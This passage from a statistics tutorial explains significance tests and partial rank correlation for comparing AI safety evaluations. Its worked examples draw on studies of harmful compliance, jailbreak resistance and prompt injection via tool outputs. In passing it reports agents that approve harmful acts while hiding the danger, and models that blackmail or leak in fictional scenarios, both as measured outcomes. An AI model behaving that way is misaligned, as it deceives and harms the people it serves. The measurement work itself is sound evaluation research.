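This is the hypergeometric distribution. For a = 9 it gives 167,960 × 1,140 / 5,586,853,480, or 0.034. The more extreme outcomes, with 10, 11 or 12 harmful responses under A, add 0.007, for a total of 0.041. Getting 9 or more under B is equally likely because the groups are the same size, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.082.

When the groups differ in size, a result has no exact mirror image, and statisticians disagree about what to add to the p-value for the other direction. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) compares how six models treat teenage users on 43 queries about substance use or sex and 75 requests for film and TV recommendations. A judge model labelled each response as appropriate for a teenager or not. Gemini 3 Flash responded inappropriately to 8 of the 43 queries and 25 of the 75 recommendation requests,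 and the published p-value is 0.094.

That figure comes from R's rule, which adds the probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. Fisher preferred to double the one-sided p-value, which here gives 0.129. The two rules differ so much because about 12 of the 33 inappropriate responses would be expected among the 43 queries by chance. A count of 16 is as far above 12 as the observed 8 is below it, but 16 is very slightly more probable than 8, so R's rule leaves it out. *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984) reproduces a 1946 letter in which Fisher defends doubling on the grounds that a researcher who would act on a result in either direction should halve the threshold for each. A paper with unequal groups should report which rule its software uses.

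For the other five models, the gap between the two sets of queries ranged from 34 to 80 percentage points, with p < 0.001 for each model. All six models did worse on the recommendation requests. Misra and colleagues suspected that the models react to alarming words, which those requests lack. Fisher's test cannot establish this, because a request for a film differs from a question about e-cigarettes in many other ways.

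### Why the chi-squared test gives a smaller p-value

The chi-squared test is the usual large-sample alternative. For the 9-against-3 example, its statistic is

40 × (9 × 17 − 11 × 3)² / (20 × 20 × 12 × 28) = 4.29

This gives p = 0.038, less than half of Fisher's 0.082. A common rule allows the chi-squared test when every expected count (the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total) is at least 5. The example meets this rule, with expected counts of 6, 6, 14 and 14, but the p-values still differ.

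Most of the gap arises because the chi-squared test replaces whole-number counts with a smooth curve. In a bar chart of the possible outcomes, the bar for 9 harmful responses stretches from 8.5 to 9.5. The test measures the area under the curve from 9 upwards, so it misses about half of that bar and half of the matching bar on the other side. The two missing halves account for 0.034 of the 0.044 gap. In 1934 Yates proposed a *continuity correction* that starts the area at 8.5 instead. The corrected test gives p = 0.084, close to Fisher's result.

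### Why Fisher's test is conservative

Fisher's test is *conservative*, meaning its false positive rate is below the chosen threshold, because exact p-values change in large steps. With 12 harmful responses in total, a 10-to-2 split gives p = 0.014 and a 9-to-3 split gives p = 0.082, and no value in between is possible. At a threshold of 0.05, the test therefore has a false positive rate of 1.4% for that total. If both conditions have a true compliance rate of 30%, the rate averaged over all possible totals is 2.5%. The uncorrected chi-squared test's rate is 5.3%, slightly above the threshold.

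Fisher's test gives fewer false positives than its significance level allows, and this gap shrinks slowly as samples grow. Yates reproduces figures that the statistician Joseph Berkson published in 1978 for one-sided tests at the 5% level, where both true rates are 50%. With 20 observations per group, Fisher's test gave false positives 2.1% of the time and the chi-squared test 4.2%. With 200 per group, the rates were 4.0% and 4.9%.

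### Should the total number of harmful responses count as fixed?

Fisher's test considers only tables with 12 harmful responses in total, even though that total isn't known before the experiment. Restricting the tables this way is called *conditioning on the margins*. In 1945 George Barnard proposed a test that also counts tables with other totals.

Suppose all three behaviours tested under one condition draw harmful responses and none of the three under the other do. Given that three of the six responses are harmful, the chance that all three fall under the first condition is 1 in 20. Barnard reasoned that if every response has the same probability of being harmful, the chance of this exact table is at most 1 in 64. Counting the reverse result too doubles each chance, so Fisher's test gives p = 0.10 and Barnard's gives p = 0.031.

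Yates points out that 1/64 is 1/20 multiplied by 20/64, the chance of getting three harmful responses out of six. The dispute is over whether the 20/64 belongs in a p-value. Yates, like Fisher, held that it does not, because the total number of harmful responses gives almost no evidence of whether the conditions differ and only indicates how much of a difference the data could reveal.

Yates supports conditioning on the total number of harmful responses with a betting argument, which also works for models. Suppose two equally harmful models each have a 50% chance of responding harmfully to each of five behaviours. The chance that the first gives at least three more harmful responses than the second is 5.5% overall, but it is 10.3% if the two models give five harmful responses in total, 2.4% if they give six, and zero if they give two or fewer. A gambler who knew the total and used these figures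 would win money from one who relied on 5.5%. By 1949, Barnard had changed his mind and accepted Fisher's position.

Yates blames the conservatism of Fisher's test on the fixed threshold rather than the test itself. Berkson had imagined a trial in which a new drug cured 30 of 35 patients and the old one cured 24 of 35. Fisher's one-sided p-value was 0.077, which Berkson thought might lead doctors to discard a good drug. Yates replied that a p-value of about 1 in 13 is still evidence for the drug, and that researchers should report the actual p-value whenever the data are counts.

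Many later statisticians disagree with Yates. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* puts the information lost through conditioning at up to 26%, and *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* describes the resulting conservatism as "truly problematic". There are three main alternatives:

- **Barnard's test**, in the version most software offers, ranks all possible tables by the chi-squared statistic. For each possible shared compliance rate, it finds the probability of a table at least as extreme as the observed one. The highest of these probabilities is the p-value.
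- **Boschloo's test**, from 1970, works the same way but ranks the tables by Fisher's p-value. Its own p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so it is at least as powerful, and its false positive rate still cannot exceed the threshold.
- **The mid-p value** keeps Fisher's fixed totals but counts only half the probability of the observed table. It is easy to calculate but does not guarantee the false positive rate.

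These are the two-sided results for 9 of 20 against 3 of 20:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.084 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.082 |
| Barnard's test | 0.0498 |
| Fisher's test with mid-p | 0.048 |
| Boschloo's test | 0.042 |
| Chi-squared, uncorrected | 0.038 |

Whether this result counts as significant depends on the test, so here too the team should choose before it sees the labels.

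Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) report in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that Fisher's mid-p test has excellent power and that its false-positive rate rarely exceeds the significance threshold, and then only slightly. In 2009 they had already written that the traditional Fisher's test should practically never be used, and recommended mid-p or an unconditional test such as Boschloo's. Both alternatives moderately reduce the sample size needed. Detecting a rise in compliance from 3% to 20% with 80% power takes 60 behaviours per condition with Fisher's test and 52 with either alternative.

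For most unpaired comparisons of models, Boschloo's test is better than Fisher's because it has more power and still controls false positives. Yates's case for Fisher's test is strongest when a team randomly splits a fixed set of behaviours between the conditions and the model always answers a given prompt in the same way. If the condition has no effect, the total number of harmful responses is then fixed before the split, and Fisher's test matches the design exactly.

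### McNemar's test for the same behaviours

McNemar's exact test is the coin-toss calculation from the early fine-tuning example, where 10 behaviours changed one way and 2 the other. It uses only the *discordant pairs*, the behaviours with one harmful response and one harmless one. With n discordant pairs, of which c go in the less common direction, the exact two-sided p-value is

2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ

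(If the pairs split evenly, p is 1.)

Now suppose the 9 harmful responses under A and the 3 under B come from the same 20 behaviours. Those totals are compatible with four different sets of results:

| Harmful in both | Only under A | Only under B | In neither | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
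| 0 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.146 | 0.092 |

The rates of 45% and 15% are not enough to determine which row is correct. The upper rows are more plausible, because a behaviour that draws a harmful response under one condition is usually more likely to draw one under the other. But even the top two rows have exact-test p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. The totals determine the discordant counts only in special cases, for example when one condition has no harmful responses, so every discordant pair must go the same way.

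Researchers should therefore release the label for each behaviour under each condition. If they can't, for instance because the prompts are dangerous, the four counts in a row of this table are enough for McNemar's test.

The p-value does not depend on how many behaviours kept the same label. If six behaviours changed label, all in the same direction, the p-value is 0.031 whether the test set has 20 behaviours or 2,000, although the difference in compliance is 30 percentage points in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Reports should therefore always give the difference in rates alongside the p-value.

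### Exact or mid-p?

McNemar's exact test is even more conservative than Fisher's. Fagerland and colleagues calculated false positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and correlation, with 10 to 100 pairs. These are the average rates at a 5% threshold:

| Version of McNemar's test | 10 to 30 pairs | All settings | Highest rate in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
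| Mid-p | 2.1% | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Large-sample, uncorrected | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The mid-p version's false positive rate never exceeded 5%, although nothing in its definition guarantees this. The large-sample version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the settings, but never by much. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p version 43. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact version. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p in small and moderate samples.

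One of their examples has the same discordant pairs as the second row of the table above. Doctors checked 21 children for a lung complication before and after a stem cell transplant. It appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. These counts give p = 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p.

Mid-p is a sensible default for paired labels if the team commits to it in advance. However, it makes statistical significance easier to reach in very small studies. Five changes in the same direction give an exact p-value of 0.0625 but a mid-p of 0.031. Five behaviours are still weak evidence for a general claim about a model's safety.

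### One word changed in 75 requests

To isolate the effect of alarming words, Misra and colleagues rewrote each of the 75 recommendation requests with a single word changed. "Popular TV series", for example, became "explicit TV series", and other versions used "naughty" or "vulgar". Each request now had its own control, so they used McNemar's exact test for each of the 18 combinations of model and word. These are five of them:

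| Model and word | Became inappropriate | Became appropriate | Change in inappropriate responses | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, "vulgar" | 18 | 16 | +2.7 points | 0.864 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, "naughty" | 12 | 24 | −16.0 points | 0.065 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, "vulgar" | 15 | 23 | −10.7 points | 0.256 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, "explicit" | 3 | 18 | −20.0 points | 0.0015 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, "explicit" | 44 | 1 | +57.3 points | < 0.001 |

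In most combinations, the alarming word made the responses safer, largely because the models refused more often. All three words made Gemini 3 Flash's responses much less safe.

The discordant counts include label changes that cancel out in the overall rates. "Vulgar" barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's overall rate, yet 34 of its 75 responses changed label. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. "Naughty" lowered Claude's rate by nearly as much as "explicit" lowered Qwen3.5-4B's, but the evidence for an effect is much weaker because so many of Claude's responses changed in the opposite direction.

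Misra and colleagues published these counts, so anyone can redo the tests. The paper reports p < 0.001 for Qwen3.5-4B, but 18 changes in one direction and 3 in the other give p = 0.0015. It also reports no significant effect on Claude for any word, although the mid-p value for "naughty" is 0.047. With 18 comparisons, one result just under 0.05 is weak evidence of an effect.

The paired design removes differences between the original requests, but the new word also changes what the user wants. A teenager who asks for an explicit film wants something different from one who asks for a popular film. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that models may be reacting partly to a more serious request and not just to a word.

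### Sparse harm categories

Dividing a benchmark into categories can leave very few harmful responses in each. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* compared models trained to be virtuous with models trained to be subordinate to humans, on up to 300 HarmBench behaviours in six categories. It used the chi-squared test unless an expected count was below 5, in which case it used Fisher's exact test.

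In the chemical and biological category, the published rates for the two Qwen-based models correspond to 0 and 3 harmful responses out of 40. The expected count is 1.5 per model, so the paper used Fisher's test, which gave p = 0.241. In the illegal activities category, the counts were 3 and 8 out of 65. The expected count is 5.5, just above the cut-off, so the paper used the chi-squared test, which gave p = 0.115. Fisher's test would have given p = 0.206. One fewer harmful response from each model would have lowered the expected count to 4.5, and the paper would have used the stricter Fisher's test.

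The paper also mixes two versions of the chi-squared test. Recalculating from the published rates gives the reported p-values for the Mistral-based models only with the continuity correction, and for the Qwen-based models only without it. The p-values in the two sets of tables are therefore not directly comparable. Using Boschloo's test or mid-p throughout would have avoided both problems.

A paired test would have been better still, because every model faced the same behaviours. For 0 against 3, pairing makes no practical difference: if the judge scored the same 40 behaviours for both models, all three discordant pairs go one way and the exact p-value is 0.25. It could matter for the overall comparison, where the harmful rates were 9.3% and 15.4% and the unpaired p-value was 0.029. The paper also did not correct for multiple comparisons, as Holm's method would, and says so. (Cochran's Q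 test extends McNemar's to three or more models at once.)

### What a cut-off hides

A yes-or-no label hides differences in severity. Under the judge's instructions in Misra and colleagues' study, pornography and a list of films with one R-rated title both count as inappropriate.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* recorded both a yes-or-no outcome and a graded score in its tests of agents ordered to do something harmful, such as release a contaminated batch of food. Its main measure was whether the agent signed off on the act, regardless of whether it warned the people at risk or hid the danger. It also computed a harm score from 1 to 10, on which signing off with a warning scores 5 or 6 and signing off while hiding the danger scores 9 or 10.

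Converting graded scores to yes-or-no outcomes also discards information. If scores follow a normal distribution and a condition shifts them all slightly, splitting them at the median keeps about 64% of the information about the shift, so a team would need 157 yes-or-no labels to match 100 graded scores. If the cut-off is so high that only 10% of responses count as harmful, about 34% of the information remains. The loss is smaller when most scores are zero, because the main difference is then between refusing and not refusing, which a low cut-off preserves.

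The choice of cut-off can also decide the result. In this hypothetical example, a judge scores 20 responses per condition from 1 to 5, with different behaviours in each condition:

| Scores counted as harmful | Harmful under A | Harmful under B | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and above | 12 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 3 and above | 10 | 3 | 0.041 |
| 4 and above | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 only | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

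A paper that reported only the second row would describe a rise in harmful responses from 15% to 50%. Six responses under A that scored exactly 3 account for nearly all of that rise. The worst responses were slightly more common under B. The Mann-Whitney test on the full scores gives p ≈ 0.19.

A researcher who tries a few cut-offs and keeps the one that "separates the conditions best" has in effect run several tests and reported the smallest p-value, even if they didn't intend to cheat.

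A judge's instructions can act as a cut-off too. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* also asked models whether they would say each of 779 statements about subjects such as gaining power and accepting human oversight. Agreeing was the risky answer for about half of the statements, and disagreeing was for the rest. A judge classified the same responses under two sets of instructions, one giving it more discretion than the other. In one comparison, the virtuous model's rate of risky answers was 53.5% with more discretion and 55.1% with less, while the rate for a generic helpful and harmless model rose from 37.1% to 48.6%. The gap between them shrank from 16 points to 6.5, and the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.016. The virtuous model had the higher rate under both sets of instructions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. The paper published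 both versions.

When a judge gives graded scores, the main test should use them. If a decision requires a yes-or-no rate, the team should fix the cut-off before collecting responses and base it on what the scores mean. For example, the cut-off could be the lowest score at which an answer would help someone do harm. The team should also publish the counts at every other cut-off.

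## How does partial rank correlation adjust for a confound?

AgentHarm scores how much of each harmful task an agent completes, so a model can earn a good safety score by refusing the tasks or by attempting them and failing. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm and two other safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, but it is a small model with the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its safety score alone does not show how much of that result came from refusal and how much from incompetence.

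Capability can confound any comparison across many models. Two safety benchmarks might agree on which models are safest only because weak models fail the harmful tasks in both. Partial rank correlation estimates how closely two measures still agree after adjusting for capability, with each model counted as one observation.

### Spearman's correlation

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation calculated on ranks instead of values. It runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to +1, when they are identical. Without ties, it simplifies to

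ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models.

In this hypothetical example, six models take two safety benchmarks, A and B. The table lists them from least to most capable, and a higher rank on a benchmark means a safer model. (The last two columns belong to the adjustment below.)

| Capability rank | Rank on A | Rank on B | Residual on A | Residual on B |
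|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | +0.29 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | +1.06 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −0.06 | +0.94 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1.17 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | +0.71 | −0.29 |

The squared differences between the ranks on A and B sum to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66, and the benchmarks seem to agree fairly well. But scores on both also tend to fall as capability rises, with a rank correlation of −0.89 for each.

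### Taking out the confound

Call the two measures x and y and the confound z. The partial correlation of x and y is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r is the Spearman correlation of the two variables in its subscript. Suppose two safety scores correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability. Then the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.22. The 0.49 is 0.70 × 0.70, the correlation that the shared link with capability would produce by itself. That leaves 0.11. Capability also accounts for 49% of the variance in each set of ranks, and dividing by 0.51 expresses the 0.11 relative to the variation that remains.

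Adjustment can also strengthen a correlation that the confound was masking. If one score has a correlation of 0.50 with capability, the other has a correlation of −0.50 with it, and the two scores are uncorrelated with each other, their partial correlation after adjusting for capability is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33.

Regression gives the same answer as the formula and makes the adjustment easier to see. In the six-model example, a straight line fitted to the ranks predicts that the least capable model will rank 5.71 on both benchmarks. It actually ranks 6 on A and 5 on B, so its residuals (actual rank minus predicted rank) are +0.29 and −0.71. The Pearson correlation between the two columns of residuals is −0.59. Weaker models tend to rank as safer on both benchmarks, but models that rank as safer than their capability predicts on one benchmark tend to rank as less safe than predicted on the other.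 To adjust for several confounds, the researcher includes all of them in the regression.

Wang and colleagues use a variant of this calculation that ranks the residuals again before correlating them, which would change −0.59 to −0.77. In their own data, the extra step changed one correlation from +0.74 to +0.75 and another from +0.49 to +0.41, so a paper should specify which variant it uses.

Kendall's partial tau uses the same formula, with Kendall's tau in place of ρ. Tau is the share of pairs of models that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the six models, the partial tau is only −0.15. Tau is usually closer to zero than ρ, but a gap this wide mostly reflects how little can be concluded from six models.

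### Testing an adjusted correlation

The usual test converts the partial correlation r into a t statistic:

t = r√((n − 3) / (1 − r²))

A partial rank correlation with one confound has n − 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than an unadjusted correlation, because estimating the confound's effect uses one up. With k confounds, there are n − 2 − k. *Complement and immunoglobulin profiles in ANCA-associated vasculitis with renal involvement*, a medical study, applies this rule to residuals of ranks. To give p < 0.05 with one confound, a partial correlation must be at least 0.47 in size with 19 models, 0.67 with ten, and 0.88 with six. The −0.59 in the example gives p = 0.29.

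The t distribution is exact for normally distributed data. For other data, it is an approximation that needs a large enough sample, as *Function of Cancer Associated Genes* points out for the unadjusted test. Ranks are not normally distributed and groups of models are small, so a permutation test is a useful check.

For an unadjusted correlation, the researcher shuffles one column of ranks many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one. Among four Mistral models, Wang and colleagues found a perfect correlation of −1.00 between capability and avoiding misaligned behaviour. Four models have only 24 possible orders, and two of them give a perfect correlation (+1 or −1), so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

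For adjusted correlations, Wang and colleagues shuffled the outcome's residuals 99,999 times per test. Shuffling the outcome itself would break its link with capability as well as its link with the safety score, so the shuffled data would not be a fair comparison for the real data. The result is approximate, because residuals from a fitted line are not perfectly exchangeable.

When the confound is a category, researchers can hold it fixed by shuffling values only within each category. *UtilityBench* (2026) compares how serious people and language models consider various errors to be. Some groups of records might get high ratings from both, so it shuffled the models' ratings only among records in the same group. None of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one, which gave p = (1 + 0) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.0001. The added 1 counts the real arrangement, so the p-value can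 never be zero.

### Two conditions as a variable

A comparison of two conditions fits the same framework if we code condition A as 0 and condition B as 1. In the earlier Mann-Whitney example, with five behaviours per condition, the scores' rank correlation with the condition is 0.59. Any rearrangement of the scores that raises this correlation also raises U, so counting all 252 arrangements gives the same p-value as before, 0.095. The t approximation gives about 0.07. The correlation of 0.59 is stronger than it looks, because a variable with only two values has many ties. With equal groups, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.87, even if every score under B is higher than every score under A.

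Coding the condition as a number makes it possible to adjust for a confound, which the Mann-Whitney test cannot do. Suppose the responses under B also tended to be longer, with response length correlating at 0.52 with the condition and 0.81 with the score. The partial correlation between condition and score is then 0.34, with p ≈ 0.37. Most of the apparent effect of the condition goes with length. (Whether to adjust for length at all is a causal question, since a refusal is short because it is a refusal.)

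Like the Mann-Whitney test, this correlation ignores pairing. In the earlier example where fine-tuning raised the scores of ten behaviours by 0.04 each, the correlation between condition and score is 0.09, which the t approximation would not find significant. Shuffling the two scores only within each behaviour, as *UtilityBench* did within its groups, takes the pairing into account. The real arrangement is then one of the two most extreme out of 1,024, so p = 0.002, the same as for the signed-rank test. If a paired comparison also needs adjusting for length, it is simpler to regress the differences in score on the differences in length and test whether the score still changes when length does not.

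### Do safety benchmarks measure more than capability?

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on GPQA and on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. Only AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge had enough models to analyse. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions planted in the output of its tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of what other agents did.

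They then compared the safety scores with three outcomes from outside these benchmarks: success at ordinary customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. The top row gives unadjusted correlations with capability, and the other rows give partial correlations after adjusting for it:

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
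|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| AgentHarm safety | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |
| InjecAgent robustness | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| R-Judge, safe records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |

The only significant partial correlation is between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance (+0.72, 19 models, permutation p = 0.0005). Because models from the same developer may resemble one another, Wang and colleagues also resampled whole developers. This gave a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97, so the estimate is much less precise than the p-value suggests.

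Adjusting for capability probably made little difference to this result, because the formula barely changes a correlation when the confound is only weakly correlated with both variables. Capability's correlation with jailbreak resistance is +0.08. Across the 18 models tested on all three benchmarks, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and developer-reported GPQA scores is +0.11. So Llama-3.1-8B's combination of low capability and a high safety score was not the general pattern.

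AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues interpret the +0.72 correlation as agreement between two tests of the same thing, not as evidence that either measures safety in general. The result also leaves out two models that had no valid AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would be +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90. Such high scores are plausible because an agent that cannot use its tools completes few harmful tasks and so scores as very safe.

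Adjustment matters more for task success. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlates at +0.71 with MMLU, and the capability average correlates at +0.60 with task success. If we use MMLU as a proxy for the capability average, capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.71 × 0.60 = 0.43 between R-Judge and task success. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.19, which was not significant.

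After adjusting for capability, the study found no detectable correlation between any safety score and task success, but it could easily have missed one. With 18 models, the smallest correlation it could reliably detect was about 0.62. For AgentHarm, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23, which includes a strong tendency for safer models to be worse at ordinary tasks. The adjustment may have removed only part of the confound, because MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge rather than skill with tools.

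### Correlations that depend on a few models

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.02 between how well a model recognised safe records on R-Judge and how safe it was on AgentHarm. Early in the project, when they had scores for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

The first result was weak evidence. With seven models, an unadjusted correlation must be about 0.75 in size to reach p < 0.05, and −0.64 gives p ≈ 0.12. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in size, which is about how often seven unrelated pairs of ranks would by chance. The +0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

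Correlations in larger groups can also change when models are added. Among 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, which suggested that more capable models behaved worse. After newer models were added, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.25 to +0.78, which does not settle whether the newer models follow a different pattern.

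Leaving out one model at a time is an easy way to find such problems. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlated a measure of harmful behaviour after reinforcement learning with model size and with capability. Bootstrap intervals for both correlations excluded zero in all three training environments, but in one environment, leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12 for size and 0.10 for capability. One large Llama model strongly influenced the correlation with size, and the weakest Qwen model did the same for capability. The bootstrap resampled training seeds within each model, so its intervals covered differences between training runs but not the choice of models.

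### The form of the control matters

Controlling for capability can mean several different calculations. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. For each pair among 38 models, they used a file-compression method to measure how differently the two models structured their answers to open-ended prompts, then measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

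Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. But capability is related to both measures, so Tieman and Markou adjusted for each pair's average accuracy and for the gap between its two models. They entered these controls in three ways, and the table gives the average correlation over the ten benchmarks:

| Control for capability | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.318 to −0.220 |
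| Linear: accuracy and gap | −0.077 | −0.188 to +0.034 |
| Quadratic: the same, with squares and their product | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 |
| Rank: ranks of accuracy and gap | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |

Of the three controls, only the linear one gives an interval that includes zero. It fits worst because capability's relation to the ranked measures is curved. After the linear adjustment, the squares and the product still explained about 30% of the remaining variation in the ranks for shared mistakes. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the remaining influence of capability pushed the two measures in the same direction, which made the negative correlation look weaker. In another study, it could create a false correlation.

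The quadratic and rank controls gave closely matching results, which is good evidence that the rank control was adequate here. It would not be adequate if the relation between a measure and capability changed direction, because a straight line through ranks cannot fit a rise followed by a fall. Harmful task completion could plausibly follow this pattern if weak models fail at the tasks, stronger ones succeed and the strongest refuse. A team should therefore plot each measure against capability before relying on the adjustment.

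The result depends on which controls are used as well as on their form. The partial rank correlation was −0.053 when adjusting for the gap in accuracy alone and −0.148 when adjusting for both the gap and the average.

The sample size is also easy to overstate, because the 38 models form 703 pairs but each model appears in 37 of them. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.08 on a single benchmark would be significant. Tieman and Markou instead resampled whole models to calculate intervals for each benchmark. In simulations with no true correlation, these intervals excluded zero 3.0% of the time, which is slightly cautious for a 95% interval.

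### Values or ranks?

Ranks are not always the better choice. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured how sharply 14 models' internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Models with a sharper separation tended to comply less often with 20 harmful prompts. Pearson's correlation, which uses the raw values, was −0.546 (p = 0.043), while Spearman's, which uses ranks, was −0.423 (p = 0.13). Messenger reports both and describes the signal as moderate.

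Messenger also published the values for all 14 models, so we can see why the two results differ. One reason to distrust Pearson's correlation is that the most extreme separation score, 8.37, lies above its own 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. If that score were 5.80, the middle of the interval, the model would still rank highest and Spearman's correlation would not change, but Pearson's would weaken to −0.53 (p = 0.053).

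Spearman's correlation has a different weakness in these data. Eight models complied with between 75% and 100% of the prompts, a range of only five responses out of 20. Ranking spreads them over places 7 to 14, which gives small, possibly accidental differences as much weight as the large ones among the safer models. If these eight were treated as tied, Spearman's correlation would be −0.67. Tying them after seeing the data would not be a fair test, but the change shows how much the result depends on differences of a few responses.

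The two p-values therefore don't justify different conclusions. Both correlations are negative and moderate, and 14 models are too few to tell them apart. Five of the 14 are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so there are even fewer independent observations. Ranks are the safer default, except when equal steps in score are meaningful and many models have nearly the same score. A team should report both analyses, whichever it chooses as the main one.

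## When does adjusting for a confound mislead?

Adjusting for capability or response length can remove too little of a confound, remove part of the effect under study, or create an association that did not exist. The partial correlation formula cannot show whether any of these has happened, because it uses only three correlations, regardless of what produced them.

### A badly measured confound

Suppose capability fully explains a correlation of 0.60 between two safety benchmarks, and both depend on it equally. Adjusting for true capability would leave a correlation of zero. Researchers only have a test score, though, and part of any test score is noise. The score's *reliability* is the share of its variance that reflects the ability it is meant to measure. With a reliability of 0.7, the score accounts for only 70% of the 0.60, which is 0.42, and the partial correlation is

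(0.60 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.31

With 42 models, this leftover correlation would be significant at p < 0.05.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this *residual confounding* with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation over 120 days was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time.

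Larger samples generally make the problem worse, because they make it easier to detect the leftover correlation. These are some of Westfall and Yarkoni's false positive rates for a nominal 5% test, when the confound explains the whole association:

| Observations | True correlation of the confound with each variable | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
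| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

A comparison of 30 models therefore has a fairly low risk of a false positive from this source, but its estimate is as biased as a larger study's would be.

The remedy is to include the reliability in the calculation. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate it from several measures of the same thing. If only one measure is available, they suggest trying a range of assumed values. In the benchmark example, this means dividing the confound's correlations by the square root of the assumed reliability before using the formula. (For ranks the result is approximate.)

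| Assumed reliability of the capability score | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.31 |
| 0.9 | +0.25 |
| 0.8 | +0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.33 |

If a team cannot rule out a reliability of 0.7, it should not claim that the benchmarks share anything beyond capability. Repeating the test can show how noisy it is, but not whether it measures the right ability.

### Adjusting for a consequence

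Whether to adjust for a variable depends on what causes what, which researchers often draw as a diagram with arrows. These are three possibilities:

- Capability → score on benchmark A, and capability → score on benchmark B. Capability is a confound, and adjusting for it is right.
- Fine-tuning → longer answers → more harm. Length is a *mediator*, a step on the way from the condition to the outcome.
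- Fine-tuning → more compliance → longer answers. Length is a consequence of the outcome.

Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. If fine-tuning makes a model give fuller instructions for a nerve agent, the extra detail adds to the harm, and comparing only answers of equal length would hide that increase.

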